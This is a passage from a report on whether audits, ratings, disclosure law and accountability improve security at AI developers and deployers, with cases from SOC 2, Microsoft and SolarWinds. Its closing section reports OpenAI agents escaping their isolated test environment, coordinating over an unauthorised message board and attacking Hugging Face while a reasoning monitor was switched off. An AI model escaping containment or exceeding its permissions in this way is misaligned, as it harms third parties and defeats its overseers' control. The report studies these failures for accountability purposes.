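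Certified sites might have looked worse because more of them were shops, which have more opportunities to mistreat users than personal pages do. Edelman checked this by comparing only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained. A more serious limitation is that SiteAdvisor did not test exactly what TRUSTe certified. A site could follow its privacy policy fully and still send its customers too much email.

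A second seal, from BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its members were slightly more trustworthy than average. The evidence therefore counts against lax certificates rather than certificates in general. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

SOC 2 should attract a better mix of companies than TRUSTe did, because a licensed accountant has to sign the report and large customers require it from careful and careless suppliers alike. That advantage shrinks as reports become cheaper and faster to get, because a careless company that can buy one in a few days without changing anything has little reason not to.

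### Auditors who told the truth

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as software companies do for SOC 2.

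The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into a group that kept this system and a group of 233 that had a new one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports had been accurate.

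Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny airborne particles such as soot). Independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit, which suggests they knew what figure their clients needed.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups, and the same firms reported more truthfully in the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

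Factories in the new system also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could penalise them heavily.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified companies, because factories got the new system by chance and careful ones could not opt into it. But the researchers introduced the changes, including random assignment and repeated measurements, largely as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much either of these two would achieve without the other.

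An auditor who measures smoke is also easier to check, because a second engineer can return to the same chimney with the same instrument. No instrument measures whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a factory, whereas SOC 2 reports go to customers, who can take their business elsewhere but may never learn that a report was wrong.

### Which remedies does this support?

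The Gujarat experiment supports changing who selects and pays auditors and checking their work, but it gives little support to just reminding them to be independent. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, already expects auditors to be independent in fact and appearance, as TechInformed notes. METR's auditor states this duty in its report.

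A central fund is easiest to set up where the law requires an audit. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems don't need an outside assessor, and those that do generally choose one from an approved list. Legislators could instead have an authority assign the assessor and collect a standard fee. For a voluntary report like SOC 2, a group of large customers could do something similar by accepting only reports from auditors it had assigned. The customers would have to keep to this rule even when a popular supplier refused.

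Repeated checks need less cooperation. Suppose the screening company's auditor tests whether 400 fake hiring records can distort the company's rankings. A second team could repeat the test at one in five audited companies. At €20,000 a test, this would add an average of €4,000 to the cost of each audit, and no auditor would know in advance which results the second team would check. The method suits technical standards with a pass mark. It would be less useful for a management-system certificate, because a second team could confirm that a risk register exists but would have no measurement to repeat.

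Delve, the accused supplier, offered free re-audits. These do not fix the auditor's incentive if Delve pays for them and helps to choose the auditor. They could still reassure customers if each customer picked an auditor with no other ties to Delve.

Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by reading the whole report and checking whether its scope includes the product they are buying, what period it covers, what exceptions the auditor found and who the auditor was. They have a reason to do this because, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns, a company that relied on a flawed certificate may be the one that faces liability. But 200 buyers who each read the same 40 pages will together spend far more effort than one well-paid auditor would, and most of them lack the skill to spot a fabricated test.

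Rules for auditing AI management systems were already becoming stricter before the scandal. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. This should help with incompetent auditors, but it leaves a conflict of interest, because companies still pay the bodies that certify them.

Since the scandal, the visible changes have come mainly from individual companies. LiteLLM and Context AI moved to Vanta. In March, LiteLLM had also planned to renew its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but its *Data Privacy and Security* page now mentions only its SOC 2 Type 2 report when answering whether the company has been audited or certified.

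In August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compared the market for SOC 2 reports to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. RISCPoint sells compliance services, so the warning is also advertising, but the comparison is useful because of the reforms that followed. In 2002, the US Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The board's inspections do not cover SOC 2 reports. Instead, the accounting firms that issue them review one another's work under a programme run by their professional body.

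## Do organisations do what their rules and policies say?

An auditor can ask to see a company's internal records, such as who opened a file last month, but almost everyone else has to judge the company by what it publishes. Frontier developers publish long documents about security, so outsiders can compare their promises over time but can rarely check whether they are kept. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, publish much less, so researchers mostly have to ask the deployers' staff.

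### What the ratings of developers measure

The latest broad rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as outside testing, whistleblowing policies and published safety frameworks, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

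A company could earn a good grade from the Future of Life Institute and still guard its model weights badly. The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

Researchers at SaferAI, another nonprofit, looked at security more directly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, from 0% if the text did not mention the subject to 100% if it was exemplary. For measures to stop theft or a model's escape, Amazon scored 74%, because it spent nearly three pages on them and named its encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. Naver scored zero, as did xAI, which had written only that it had "implemented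 appropriate information security standards".

These scores measure only what companies' documents say. A company with excellent security but a short framework would score badly, and Amazon would keep its 74% even if its staff ignored its three-page framework. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies promised the White House, among other things, to protect their unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence of three measures: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who has access. By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each shown evidence of two measures, and eleven companies had shown evidence of none. Protecting weights had the lowest average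 score of the eight promises.

The study gives that average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the other scores. Only five companies scored any points, and if the top three scored two each, the other two scored one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48, or 17%.

Even 17% makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because several of the 16 train few models of their own and so have little to protect. By contrast, when scoring the similar case of the watermarking promise, the researchers mostly gave full marks to companies without image or audio models.

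The lowest scores came from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that rated seven developers in July 2025 on criteria including their preparation for "extreme security". On that criterion, Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3% and the other five zero.

| Rating | What it measured | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the company had published evidence of three basic measures | 67% |
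| Stelling and colleagues | How fully its framework described its security measures | 40% |
| AI Lab Watch | Preparation for extreme security | 3% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in general, without the protection of weights | C+ |

Anthropic's scores can all be right, because publishing evidence of access limits is much easier than preparing for the most capable attackers. But none of the four ratings involved testing whether an intruder could reach the weights.

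Companies' claims about their own security are no easier to check. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google DeepMind says it has reached SL2, a security level RAND designed to withstand moderate efforts by professional hackers. xAI says it can prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The commentary calls DeepMind's claim credible, although DeepMind does not justify it, and xAI's very implausible. Both judgements may be correct, but they rest largely on the companies' reputations.

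### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

Promises to publish something are easy to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 12 that did and six that did not, including Mistral and Inflection AI. They also report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share such results.

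More often, a company changes the promise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have told a reader about the changes. These are some of them:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | Did the company's account identify the change? |
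|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plan audits of its security, expected to include independent checks and attacks by well-known experts | A more general statement, in a separate compliance document | No |
| Anthropic | Delete model weights, as a last resort if it could not secure them | Removed | Yes, as part of a general move away from such pledges |
| OpenAI | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Outside evaluation at its discretion | No |
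| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold with an example: AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partly; it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every 12 months | Partly; it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" |

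The change to Anthropic's wording on audits matters most for security. The old text described what the company expected an audit to include, such as testing a sample of its controls to see whether they worked. The new text says Anthropic regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but outsiders now have less to hold it to.

Meta's change arguably weakens a more important promise, but Meta stated it plainly in its changelog, so critics could respond. Meta was less open in March 2025, when it replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The new file dropped the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones.

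In eight revisions for which companies had published an account, Zhu found 392 changes that affected what a commitment required. The accounts omitted 118 of these (30%) and gave only the general subject of another 134, as DeepMind did with the word "sharpened". In total, 64% of the changes were either omitted or described only in general terms. The accounts were slightly better on security commitments, omitting seven of 29 changes and giving only the general subject of nine.

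Zhu also reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. Counting each of these as a strengthening lowers the share to about 48%. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new promise to hold an annual meeting does not make up for losing a promise to stop training.

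According to Zhu, companies also disclose weakened promises less fully than strengthened ones. Their accounts did not fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely, so companies seem to describe weakenings more vaguely but not omit them much more often.

Zhu did much of this coding with Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, and no second person checked it. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on which commitments had changed but poorly on whether the company had announced the change. Krippendorff's alpha for the second question was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so the 64% is a rough estimate. The individual cases are more reliable because Zhu published the old and new wording side by side.

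The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

### What legal disclosure has added

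California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

The Future of Life Institute reported that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached. But its reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

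In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises an itemised changelog with reasons, which is more than California requires. The changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Zhu found that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot compare the texts to check whether Anthropic's list of changes is complete.

Microsoft said it changed its schedule to align with "regulatory obligations", and the new 12-month interval matches the minimum in the EU code. Legislators set a minimum to raise standards at the least careful companies, but here a company with a stricter practice appears to have relaxed it to the legal level.

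In three revisions made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 60% of the changes were not fully identified in the companies' accounts. In five revisions made afterwards, the share was 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made companies less open, but there is no sign yet that it made them more open. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since whoever edited the document already has both versions.

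The AI Office is better placed than the public to check developers' security because it receives each update, could compare the versions, and can demand evidence of the security they describe. So far, the public has learned much more from these disclosures about what developers promise than about whether their security works.

### What companies keep secret, and why

Companies disclose little about how they detect disloyal staff, which systems hold the model weights, or what weaknesses their own testers have found. Their main reason is that a thief could use these details. This is a good reason to withhold some of them, such as how much data an employee can copy before an alarm goes off, because an employee who knows the limit is 50 gigabytes could copy 40.

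The need for secrecy does not justify withholding everything. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security, but point out that for each of the three measures they looked for, at least one company had published evidence. If Anthropic can reveal that it has a programme against insider threats, other companies probably can too. Without helping a thief much, a developer could also publish how many people can copy its weights, when outsiders last tested its defences, and whether it fixed the most serious problems they found.

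Secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell whether that is the motive. An independent assessor could find out by inspecting the details in private and publishing only a conclusion. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers take part in such assessments voluntarily and have considerable influence over the terms. An assessor that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The EU code requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026.

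Outsiders don't need a company's permission to test how well its public model resists misuse, which is one part of AI security. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models to find how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Anyone with an account and enough money could repeat such a test. But outsiders can't lawfully try to steal a model's weights unless the company agrees.

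### What deployers can verify

Unlike a frontier developer, a retailer that uses an AI email assistant depends for much of its security on a supplier whose systems it has never seen.

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for about an hour each. The interviewees worked in areas such as cybersecurity, data analysis, marketing and customer support, at organisations that already used AI in their core business. Ten of them described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance.

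One participant said their company could test its own security measures but could not properly verify those of the data centres it relied on. Staff could visit a data centre and look at the systems, but they would still have to trust that the data would be safe there. The company therefore could not assure its clients that its AI systems were secure.

This was one person's account, though it fits what the others said about suppliers. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the sample is not representative. The interviews also covered trustworthy AI in general, including bias and energy use, so participants may have had security problems they did not mention.

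Responsibility was often unclear within the participants' companies as well. Ten participants wanted clearer responsibilities, and some described departments that each expected another to handle compliance. Technical staff tended to talk about weaknesses in the system, while staff in areas like marketing saw security as a job for the supplier or the compliance department. In the retailer's case, the marketing team might assume that the supplier had limited the assistant's permissions, while the supplier assumed that the retailer would do it.

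One participant's employer was more careful, and let staff move data around the company only on request, through a protected connection and under close legal supervision. Three participants thought their existing security was good enough for at least part of their AI, although two of them worked in non-technical jobs.

A deployer looking for written assurance may not find much. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined documents on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Of 1,394 model cards that mentioned the EU's AI Act, 1,128 (81%) did so mostly through short statements about who was responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone achieved it. If the retailer built its assistant on such a model, it might learn from the card only that compliance was the retailer's responsibility.

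This evidence has the advantage of not relying on self-reports. But the study covered only English text on one platform, and a publisher may comply with the Act without naming it, for example by releasing a summary of its training data.

### Why companies' answers can mislead

Surveys can reach far more deployers than interviews can, but a manager can only report what she knows. Suppose the retailer's staff use 40 AI tools. The security manager knows of 25 and has had 20 of them tested. When asked what share of the company's AI tools have been tested, she honestly answers 80%, but the true figure is 50%. The 15 tools she doesn't know about are the ones staff adopted without approval, and they are probably the riskiest.

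If she then buys software that finds all 40, her answer next year will drop to 50%. The company will know more about its risks, but its survey result will be worse. A question about unapproved use has the same problem, because a company that never looks can truthfully say it has found none. An anonymous survey of staff would give a better estimate, although some employees would still hide their use.

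Answers also depend on how a question is worded. "Do you have a policy on access to AI systems?" will get more positive answers than "When did you last remove someone's access?", because a company can have a policy that nobody follows. McCormack and colleagues found that staff regarded keeping documentation up to date as tedious administrative work, and 11 of the 15 participants described difficulties with it. An inventory of AI tools could easily be out of date within a few months.

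A survey's sponsor may also influence the results. A company that sells software for finding unapproved AI tools benefits from a survey that finds many of them, and it may question its own customers, who bought the software because they were already worried. A government does not have this motive, so its survey figures deserve more trust, but they still rely on managers who may not know the answer.

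### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to a November report by the news site Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, Binance's own, was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

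ETSI's limit on permissions is the existing control most likely to have helped at that step, though how much would have depended on the access the tool needed for its normal work. For large transfers, a company can also require two people to approve the request through a separate system that the tool cannot reach. This is a conventional cybersecurity control that works whether the request comes from a person or an AI.

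### Ignorance, cost, unclear text or choice?

Frontier developers cannot claim to be unaware of their own commitments, because a company has to know what its policy says to delete a sentence from it. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and Meta listed its policy change in a changelog.

Unclear wording better explains some of the apparent failures to keep the White House promises. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and requirement. They initially disagreed on 117, largely because the wording was ambiguous. If two careful readers disagree about whether a company has kept a promise, the company may honestly believe that it has.

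But developers write their own frameworks, so they can decide how clear to be. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. They also calculated that a company would score 51% by adopting the best provision any of the 12 had already published on each subject. The highest actual score was 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of these companies could therefore make much firmer commitments without inventing anything new, though keeping them would take money and time.

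When developers don't follow their rules and policies, then, they seem mostly to be choosing not to. Cost influences that choice through the competitive pressure that supporters of binding rules describe. The public evidence supports this conclusion only for promises that outsiders can read and compare. If a developer failed to carry out a security measure it still promised, outsiders would probably not know that it had failed, or why.

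Deployers have more varied reasons. The interviews by McCormack and colleagues give a rough idea of how common each one is:

| Possible explanation | What participants described | Participants, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Concerns about how well professionals understand AI | 4 |
| Cost | Too little time or money to test for bias and reduce it | 6 |
| Unclear text | Confusion about what the AI Act means for them | 5 |
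| Missing text | No AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI | 11 |
| Choice | A rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |

In the two most common answers, 13 participants described a rush and 11 said they lacked a standard to follow. The lack of a standard would excuse their companies to some extent, but a rush is harder to excuse, because a company does not need a standard to know that it should consider the risks before it connects an AI system to its customers' data.

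Participants said bonuses often depended on company goals such as getting a system certified, which gave staff a reason to do the minimum or even to lie. An employee who reported that the email assistant had too many permissions might delay the certificate and cost her colleagues their bonuses.

Gekker and colleagues add that companies may not adopt an available security measure if it is expensive, hard to fit into their systems or beyond the capacity of their staff. This is probably true of a firm with 30 employees and no security specialist. It is less convincing for a large company that could afford to introduce the AI system.

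The most likely pattern among deployers is that senior managers choose speed, and their staff then lack the time, information or authority to make the system secure.

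## Do culture and accountability change security?

If senior managers put speed ahead of security, better standards and certificates will achieve little until those managers' priorities change. They might change if the company develops a stronger security culture (the shared priorities and habits that determine how it handles conflicts between security and speed or cost), or if managers expect to be held accountable for a failure. Most of the evidence on culture and accountability comes from conventional cybersecurity, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an important AI case.

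### Measuring a culture

Researchers usually measure security culture by surveying staff. One well-tested survey is the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire, developed in Australia by Kathryn Parsons and colleagues. Its 63 statements cover what people know, think and do about seven subjects, such as passwords, email and reporting incidents. In 2017 Parsons and colleagues reported an experiment in which 112 students took the survey and tried to tell phishing emails from genuine ones. Students with higher survey scores did better at this. The survey therefore predicts some behaviour, at least in a laboratory, where people aren't distracted by other work. It also measures individuals, so a company's average score is only a rough guide to how its managers act under deadline pressure.

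The main meta-analysis, by Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot (2019), pooled 95 papers on why employees follow security policies. Employees' attitudes, personal ethics and beliefs about what colleagues expected were more closely linked to compliance than the prospect of punishment or reward. This gives some support to putting culture first, but many of the studies relied on employees to report both their own attitudes and their own compliance. Someone at the screening company who wants to seem responsible may say that she values security and never shares her password, even if neither is true.

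Watching what people do avoids this problem but creates others. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a link about their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. A company could therefore halve its click rate by choosing less tempting test emails. Employees who had recently completed their annual security training were no less likely to click than the others.

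Few studies have linked security culture scores to actual breaches, but researchers have studied workplace safety for longer. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. If security works the same way, a low culture score may partly reflect an earlier breach.

The third method is the incident review, in which investigators read internal documents, interview staff and reconstruct decisions. They can discover why a manager ignored a warning, which a survey would not reveal. But they work with hindsight and study only organisations where something has gone wrong.

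A more useful measure might record what happens when security conflicts with other priorities. The retailer could count how many days engineers wait for an answer when they request narrower permissions, how many alerts nobody opened, and how often a failed security test delayed a launch. These numbers are harder to fake than attitudes, but researchers would still have to check whether they predict breaches.

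### The key that should have expired

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines in unusual detail how a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. The board consisted of American officials and private-sector experts. The hackers' victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

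The hackers got in with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Cloud services use such keys to sign tokens, which show that a user has logged in, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. This key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it work for business and government accounts too. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

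The board traced the intrusion to a series of decisions and omissions:

| What Microsoft did or failed to do | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Stopped replacing signing keys by hand in 2021, after a large cloud outage, without finishing an automatic system | The key still worked more than two years after its planned retirement in March 2021 |
| Had no alert for old keys | Nothing prompted staff to withdraw it |
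| Did not check whether it had issued a token itself | Its systems accepted the hackers' forgeries |
| Charged extra for the log that revealed the intrusion | The State Department noticed because it had paid for the log; customers without it could not have set the same alarm |
| Left a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for six months | Customers thought Microsoft had found the cause |

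The halt to key replacement best illustrates what "culture" means here. A manager whose main job is to keep the service running could easily postpone the work quarter after quarter, because an outage is visible within minutes and customers complain about it, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It inferred the culture from the pattern of decisions, without surveying staff. Its best evidence was a comparison with other large cloud providers, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had automated key replacement where possible and kept a record of the credentials it issued. This makes it hard to argue that Microsoft was merely unlucky. However, the board did not examine those companies' failings as closely, and most large firms would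 look worse after a seven-month investigation.

Microsoft's cloud services had many certifications, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 reports and authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. An honest auditor could therefore have approved Microsoft without objecting to the old key. Better requirements would have helped, and the board recommended them. But Microsoft had set the key's retirement date itself, so it did not need a standard to know that the key was overdue.

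### What Microsoft changed

The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines, hold senior managers to it, and consider putting new features aside until security had improved. Microsoft had already announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and it expanded the programme a month after the board's report. In September 2024 it said it had automated the replacement of its main signing keys, which deals directly with the worst failure in the case. CIO Dive reported in 2025 that Microsoft had also linked employees' performance reviews to security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* points out that Microsoft did not stop work on its core products, although it had done so during an earlier security drive in 2002.

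Microsoft also promised to link executives' pay to security. According to ITPro, a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses would depend on a review of their cybersecurity work. Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the directors to reduce his cash bonus in 2024, and they cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to more than $79 million, according to GeekWire.

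Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement gives security a 10% weight in Nadella's cash bonus, or $750,000 of his $7.5 million target. The directors scored his security work at 140% of target, which paid about $1.05 million. A score of zero would have reduced his total pay of $96.4 million by about 1%. In 2026, his pay fell to $90.6 million, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes the lower cash bonus to weak Xbox revenue.

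A 1% incentive is unlikely to change the priorities of someone who earns this much, though a public cut might embarrass him. The directors also rewarded activity more than results. Their reasons for the 140% included assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme and making progress on its goals, but they did not say whether breaches had become rarer or smaller.

Microsoft's reports have the same limitation. *Securing our future* (2026) states that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations, and that it has removed 1.4 million unused apps. These are substantial changes, since each unused app is a possible way in for attackers. More than 99% of full-time staff completed the compulsory training, which is much less impressive given the hospital study. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three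 objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. The company's April 2025 report counted 28 objectives, so outsiders cannot easily compare the two.

Neither report gives figures for breaches. Joyce (2024), a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations. But in July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's initial fix proved incomplete. One such episode cannot show that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how many others they prevented. The reforms have probably made a repeat of the 2023 intrusion much harder, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft's customers suffer fewer breaches overall.

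Microsoft's history also suggests that a good culture can fade. In 2002 its co-founder, Bill Gates, told all staff that when they had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security". The board found that Microsoft had drifted from this principle by the time it left the old key in place. Someone has to keep checking that security still comes first. The board could have done so, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

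### How law reaches inside a company

Legislators and regulators have tried several ways of making particular people answer for security, or of protecting those who speak up about it.

#### Directors

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Article 20 requires directors to approve their organisation's security measures, oversee them and attend training. It also requires national law to let authorities or courts hold directors liable for breaching these duties. If one of the most important organisations ignores the authorities' orders, they can also seek a temporary ban on its chief executive.

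Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and most were late. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them. As a result, there has so far been too little enforcement against directors to show whether the threat of it works. The duty to approve security measures should at least prevent directors from claiming that nobody told them. But it could become a formality if directors approve the measures without examining them.

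The directive covers only some AI companies. Developing AI is not one of its listed sectors, so it covers a frontier developer only through some other activity, such as running a cloud service. The screening company could easily fall outside it.

#### Security officers

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and, personally, its head of security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of misleading investors. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed those updates in 2020. The SEC alleged that the company's website described strong passwords and access controls while employees were discussing serious weaknesses in them.

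A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's attempt to treat cybersecurity as part of a company's accounting controls, but let the fraud claim about the website continue. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, which it cannot bring again, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone.

The case ended without a penalty or a verdict nearly five years after the attack became public, which shows how uncertain this form of accountability is. Companies may also have drawn the wrong lesson from it. The only claim to survive concerned a detailed public statement, so a cautious lawyer might advise an AI developer to publish less about its security. It is also awkward to hold a security chief accountable, because the people who control the budget may have refused her request for money to fix a weakness.

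In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. After hackers copied the data of 57 million people in 2016, he had arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. He was sentenced to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Sullivan was prosecuted for covering up the breach and would not have been tried for the breach alone.

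#### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about a danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on it, and brief directors at least every quarter. These briefings could be valuable because they get a warning past a manager who would prefer to ignore it.

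The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk (roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). An engineer who reported that a colleague kept model weights on a laptop might struggle to meet this test, though California's general law protects employees who report suspected breaches of any law. SB 53 does not protect the retailer's engineer who is worried about the email assistant, because her employer is not a frontier developer.

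The state's first annual summary of these reports is not due until January 2027, so SB 53 has no public record yet. Evidence from other fields is mildly encouraging. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that American companies with more reports in their internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Better-run companies may simply encourage more reports, but the result suggests that directors should worry if their hotline receives none.

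### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have been isolated found ways to reach the internet and communicate with each other, then broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own research systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research. No person told the agents to attack anyone, so responsibility depends on what people at OpenAI did beforehand.

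OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied the protections it uses for its public products to this evaluation. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. When it later ran the system's current version on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. Even so, OpenAI had already built much of the protection it needed and had left it off in a test of dangerous abilities.

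There were also warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert in June, and OpenAI's account supplies most of the other dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity |
| 5–8 July | Security staff opened an incident, fixed some weaknesses and let the evaluations resume |
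| From 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect the intrusion to its own agents |

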